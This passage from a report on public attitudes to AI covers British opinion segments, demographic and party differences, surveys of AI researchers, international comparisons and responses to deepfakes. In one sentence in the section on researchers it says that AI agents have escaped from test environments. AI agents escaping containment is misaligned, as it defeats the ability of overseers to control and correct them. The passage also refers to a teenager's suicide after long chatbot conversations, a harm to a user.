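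The experiment used only one article for each tone, so an article may have been more persuasive because it was better written or had a stronger argument. The student could not randomly assign how frightened or hopeful people felt, so explanations based on those feelings are less certain than the comparison between articles. The experiment also compared many outcomes, so some will have differed by chance.

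Even so, it fits the results from the first round of Engagious's groups, where participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives who distrusted "more regulation" in general were more willing to accept specific rules like these. A campaign for such rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that a takeover is coming, but a campaign to stop development altogether probably does, because it asks people to give up much more.

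## How audiences differ and what they do

A campaign that asks people to give something up has to find people willing to do so, and national averages are little help with this. In the UK, one group of heavy AI users can be among the most worried people in the country while another group that uses AI just as much is among the least. People with the same level of worry can also have quite different ideas of what AI is.

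### Six British segments

*UK Compass* sorts British adults into six segments by their attitudes to AI, including their concern, excitement and trust, and their views on its pace and who stands to gain from it. It uses latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in similar ways.

| Segment | Share of adults | Have used AI | Concerned about AI | Other traits |
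|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 81% | 27% | 66% are men, and 58% are excited about AI |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 83% | 46% | 38% trust the government to control AI |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 82% | 81% | 72% are middle class, and 10% trust the government to control AI |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 44% | 62% | 24% are unsure if they are excited or concerned |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 52% | 97% | 3% trust the government to control AI |
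| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 31% | 83% | 67% are 55 or older |

Concern inevitably varies far more between these segments than between age groups or the sexes, because the researchers used concern to build them. Views on sharing anonymised health records with companies and researchers are a fairer test, and these also differ between segments. 71 percent of Market Optimists are in favour, compared with 23 percent of Alarmed Populists. The number of segments is partly a choice. The researchers had used a similar scheme in California and split one of its segments in two for the UK.

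Alarmed Populists and Disengaged Traditionalists together make up 44 percent of adults. Both segments are older than average and mostly concerned about AI, but they picture it differently. Alarmed Populists are the segment most likely to describe AI as mythical or beyond human control (18 percent). One man from the Midlands called it "a God that could destroy our whole society". Disengaged Traditionalists are the most likely to describe it as fake (15 percent). One answer was "fake news and doctored pictures", which describes what people make with AI more than AI itself.

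Most people in both segments used some other image. Even among Disengaged Traditionalists, slightly more described AI as a machine (17 percent) than as a fake. Age also explains much of the share who called it fake. If the segment's members aged 55 and over called AI fake as often as their age group does nationally, and the rest did so as often as people under 25 do, the share would be about 11 percent (0.67 × 14.9 + 0.33 × 4.1). The researchers held focus groups for four of the segments but not for this one, the largest, so it is hard to know what its members mean by "fake".

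The two segments would probably react differently to the same warning, though nobody appears to have tested this. Someone who thinks AI is a sham may dismiss a takeover warning as more hype but readily believe that deepfakes are everywhere. Someone who already thinks AI is beyond control may accept the takeover warning but doubt that a regulator could do anything about it.

Both segments responded strongly to the idea that Britain depends on another country. The survey asked how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI, and randomly assigned people one of three versions of the question. Among Alarmed Populists, 23 percent answered "extremely important" to the neutral version, 45 percent when it added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and 36 percent when it added "before China does". Among Disengaged Traditionalists, the figures were 28, 44 and 39 percent.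 Only about 180 Alarmed Populists saw each version, so the difference between the American and Chinese versions could be due to chance, but the jump from 23 to 45 percent is too large to be explained that way. This jump suggests that, for these people, losing control can mean losing it to a foreign power as well as to a machine.

Trippenbach and colleagues also divided respondents to their five-country survey into segments. They identified two, Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, as the most receptive to messages about everyday harms and the most likely to take civic action. *UK Compass* instead urges funders to reach Alarmed Populists, who it says are neglected by current campaigns. These recommendations don't necessarily conflict, because Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for people who would start a movement, while the British researchers were also interested in votes. People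 who like technology may be easier to recruit than people who have given up on the government.

### Sex, age, education and ethnicity

Women are more worried about AI than men are. In the UK, they are 10 points more likely to be concerned and about half as likely to be excited (13 percent of women and 25 percent of men). Among specific risks, the gap is widest for the threat to children's safety, which concerns 65 percent of women and 51 percent of men. Deepfakes concern 82 percent of women and 73 percent of men.

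Concern rises with age, from 63 percent of British adults under 25 to 78 percent of those aged 55 and over, but dips to 58 percent among people aged 35 to 44. Many people in that age group have children at home, which may help explain the dip. Parents of children under 18 are more likely than other adults to have used AI (75 percent compared with 53) and to be excited about it (27 percent compared with 16). They are no more worried than other adults about AI's threat to children.

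British graduates are less likely to be concerned about AI than people without a degree (63 percent compared with 72). In Anthropic's national survey, however, Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than those with a high school education or less. Both results are plausible, because graduates may feel better able to cope with new technology in general but also do the kind of work that AI now does well.

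Trippenbach and colleagues found that women and poorer people were more worried in the five countries they studied, too. They suggest this is because people who are doing well tend to trust institutions and see AI as part of a system that works, while people who are struggling already think the system is against them and see AI as another part of it.

Ethnicity in the UK only partly fits this explanation. People from ethnic minorities are on average poorer than white British people, but they are more likely to be excited about AI (30 percent compared with 17), less likely to worry about deepfakes (by 15 points) and about twice as likely to trust the government on AI (31 percent compared with 16). Optimism about AI therefore goes with trust here, as Trippenbach and colleagues would predict, but disadvantage does not go with distrust. Some of the gap must come from age and place, since ethnic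 minorities in Britain are younger and more urban, and people in large cities are about twice as likely to be excited about AI as people in rural areas. *UK Compass* doesn't separate these influences.

### Party and the use of AI

American Democrats and Republicans have similar worries about AI. Anthropic found that 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans worried about job losses. They differ more on government involvement in developing and regulating AI, with 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans supporting it.

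Voters for different British parties differ more over who is to blame. When asked to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business to drive growth, 90 percent of Green voters chose reining in billionaires, compared with 55 percent of Reform voters and 47 percent of Conservatives. *UK Compass* recommends the wording about billionaires for campaigns on AI, since it appeals to most Greens and most Reform voters. But neither option, as the report quotes it, mentions AI, so people may have been thinking about other issues, such as taxes or newspapers.

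People who use AI are less worried about it. In the United States, 54 percent of those who use it at work every day worry about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who don't use it at all. In the UK, people who have used AI are almost three times as likely to be excited about it as those who haven't. As with the fear of dependency, experience may reassure people, or the keenest people may have taken it up first.

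Anthropic's survey supports the second explanation. About 6 percent of Americans used AI daily both at work and in their personal lives, and they were less worried than the public about every harm listed. But nearly two-thirds of them said they generally took up new technology early, compared with 30 percent of the public. Anthropic thinks this outlook probably explains why they were less worried.

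In the British figures, this kind of sorting could produce a gap of about 12 points in concern between users and non-users, even if using AI changed nobody's mind. If users and non-users in the same segment were equally likely to be concerned, 64 percent of all users would be concerned, compared with 77 percent of non-users, because the relaxed segments contain more users. AI use may still reassure people, since some Market Optimists may have become optimists by using it. But Pragmatic Sceptics use AI just as much and are three times as likely to be concerned.

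*UK Compass* goes further and says that knowing about AI may make people more worried. Its evidence is weak. It notes that most people are familiar with AI and most are concerned, which could be true even if familiarity reduced concern. It also describes its "AI Literacy Index" as a measure of demonstrated understanding, but according to its methods section, people rated their own familiarity with AI, so someone who feels well informed after watching alarming videos would get a high score.

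Heavy AI users in the United States want about as much government involvement as everyone else (74 percent compared with 71), although they are less inclined to slow AI down. People can be relaxed about AI and still want it regulated.

### AI researchers and the public

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues expected researchers to see AI very differently from the public. They analysed 4,260 responses from a worldwide survey of researchers in June and July 2024, and compared some of the answers with 2023 surveys of the UK public.

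Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers chose less social contact. They disagreed much more about benefits. Among the British public, 36 percent did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of researchers. Twenty-eight percent of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9 percent of researchers.

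These results are consistent if researchers see large benefits as well as large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey in which 41 percent of AI scientists, but only 21 percent of the public, thought both were high. A researcher and a member of the public may therefore agree that disinformation is a serious problem but disagree about whether AI is worth having.

Researchers also named their biggest worry. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent). Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues see this result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

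The figure for existential risk is low partly because the answers were sorted into 51 categories, with separate ones for "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent). Adding these gives a total of at most 8.4 percent, because some answers may be counted twice. That is close to the 8 percent of Civiqs's respondents who mentioned autonomous AI. Fear of takeover was therefore a minority answer in both groups, though not a negligible one among researchers.

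The low response rate is another reason for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed responses from only 4.3 percent of the researchers they invited (4,260 of 99,516). Those with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Half the sample (51 percent) agreed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. The survey also took place more than two years ago, before AI agents had escaped from test environments, so researchers might answer differently today.

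### Differences between countries

People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and trust their governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The report combines the Ipsos AI Monitor with several other surveys and covers more than 30 countries. In most of them, majorities say that the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks, although nervousness is growing.

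Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives a gloomier impression. In each of the 25 countries it covers, including India and Kenya, no more than three in ten adults were mainly excited about the growing use of AI. Much of the contrast comes from the questions. Pew let people answer that they were as worried as they were excited, and someone who expects AI to do more good than harm could still choose that answer. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52 percent of people across 30 countries were excited about products that use AI, and 53 percent said AI made them nervous, so some people must have been both.

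Expectations about the economy explain part of the difference between countries. Ipsos found that the countries with the most excitement about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people expected it to help their economy. People in fast-growing countries may have seen new technology bring better jobs, while many workers in richer countries have seen it replace their jobs.

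Trust in government probably matters too, because a person who expects the authorities to step in when something goes wrong has less reason to fear losing control. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55 percent of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI. Americans were almost evenly divided, as Futurism reports; 44 percent trusted their government to do it and 47 percent had little or no trust. But trust and optimism could both result from a growing economy, or from people's reluctance to criticise their government to a stranger.

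Some of the gap may come from who answers the surveys. Ipsos surveys people mostly online, and in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population. Pew found that educated people and those who are online almost constantly were more excited about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya. People who have barely heard of AI may change their opinion once they use it.

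### The belief that other people are easier to fool

People tend to think deepfakes influence others more than themselves. In *Support for deepfake regulation*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) asked 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023 how much deepfakes influenced their own opinions and those of the Swiss population. The average ratings were 3.5 for themselves and 4.7 for the population. The average gap was 0.77 times the typical spread in individual gaps (d = 0.77), a large effect. If the individual gaps followed a bell curve, over three-quarters of people would have rated others as more affected.

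The two averages can't both be right, because the respondents are a sample of the population. They either underestimate how much deepfakes affect them or overestimate the effect on everyone else. The detection experiments suggest the first, since most people are barely better than chance at spotting fakes, but the evidence that fakes seldom change votes suggests the second. Both could be true if people are bad at noticing fakes but not much influenced by them.

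Thinking that others are gullible predicted support for regulation only very weakly (β = 0.07). Someone who rated the effect on others one standard deviation above average would score only about 0.1 points above the average of 5.1 on the support scale. Perceived risks to the media (β = 0.27) and the economy (β = 0.25) were much better predictors.

Perceived risks to politics did not predict support for regulation, which is surprising given how much of the debate concerns elections. Vogler and colleagues suggest that people may doubt the state can deal with political deepfakes. The method may also explain the result, because it compared all the risks at once. People who worry about politics probably also worry about the media, and the analysis may have attributed their shared effect to worry about the media. The survey measured everything at one time, so these figures cannot show what caused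 people to support regulation.

People who trusted political institutions and journalism more also supported regulation slightly more (β = 0.07). In the UK, people who deeply distrust the government want regulation even more. At least 94 percent of Alarmed Populists want stronger laws on AI, although almost none of them trust the government to control it. They may have an independent regulator in mind, or they may want the laws without expecting them to work.

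### Personal responses

The simplest response to fakes is to check. Surveys in China and South Korea linked worry about deepfakes with more searching for information, but they relied on what people said they did. The posts in which X users asked Grok about Netanyahu are better evidence that people check, though they also show that checking can go wrong. Some people don't check. A woman in one of the British focus groups said that when Donald Trump posted an image of himself as Jesus, people's automatic response was that it was AI and that he "hasn't actually posted it".

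There is less evidence that fear of fakes drives people away from the news. In the British experiment with AI photographs, average interest in the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. *UK Compass* found that 42 percent of people in closely fought constituencies don't use social media for news, compared with 32 percent elsewhere, and that more of them watch television news every day. But people who watch television news instead of using social media are not avoiding the news, and these habits may be much older than deepfakes.

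Audiences also use different platforms, which limits how far a correction can spread. Two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists use Facebook, but only 5 percent use Reddit, compared with 32 percent of Pragmatic Sceptics. A fact-check that spread only on Reddit would miss nearly all Disengaged Traditionalists, the segment most inclined to call AI fake.

Some people would rather keep AI out of their own lives. Three-quarters of Americans told Anthropic that AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on tasks like that. Many employees won't get to decide. Most Disengaged Traditionalists have never used an AI tool, though probably as much from lack of interest or need as from worry. Others look for small ways around it, like the youth worker in Peterborough who advised her focus group to browse for holidays in private mode so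 that companies couldn't use what they knew about a customer to "jack the price up".

### Political responses

People who worry about AI are more politically active, at least in Britain. In the past year, 57 percent of Alarmed Populists and 53 percent of Pragmatic Sceptics said they had signed a petition, and about a quarter had contacted their MP. Among Market Optimists, 45 percent had done none of the political activities listed. *UK Compass* concludes that politicians who fail to regulate AI face a backlash from the more politically active side.

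That conclusion goes too far. People reported these actions themselves, and nothing suggests that the petitions were about AI. Someone who signed a petition to save a local hospital would count. The figures show that worried people know how to put pressure on politicians, which makes a campaign on AI feasible, but not that they have joined or would join one.

Many people also doubt that anyone will act. The researchers sorted the 48 members of their focus groups by whether they thought institutions could still do something about AI. Thirteen thought so, nine did not, and the other 26 expressed both views. Participants who talked about machines outpacing people tended to be resigned, while those who blamed the rich and powerful were more likely to demand action. The numbers are small, but the pattern would help explain how someone can be terrified of AI and do nothing about it.

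Voting is harder to interpret. Britons who had left the Labour Party since the 2024 election were more concerned about AI than those who stayed. *UK Compass* argues that trust decides where worried voters go, and that they move to the Greens if they think the state can still act and to Reform if they don't. Its figures offer little support for this. Alarmed Populists have almost no trust in the government, yet slightly more of them intend to vote Green (28 percent) than Reform (25 percent). The report also compares four regions by distrust of the government and Reform's gains since 2024. Both are low in London. Among the other three regions, Reform gained most in Scotland, where distrust was lowest (51 percent), and least in the East Midlands, where it was highest (64 percent).

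Labour lost seats to both parties in the local elections of May 2026, but the results don't show why people voted as they did. Voters rank the cost of living, immigration and the health service far above AI among their priorities. Worry about AI may be common among people who are unhappy with the government for other reasons.

Search records are one of the few sources on what people do unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through open letters, summits and warnings from famous scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The timing suggests that the story prompted people to look for a remedy, though someone who searched may have read one article and done nothing more.
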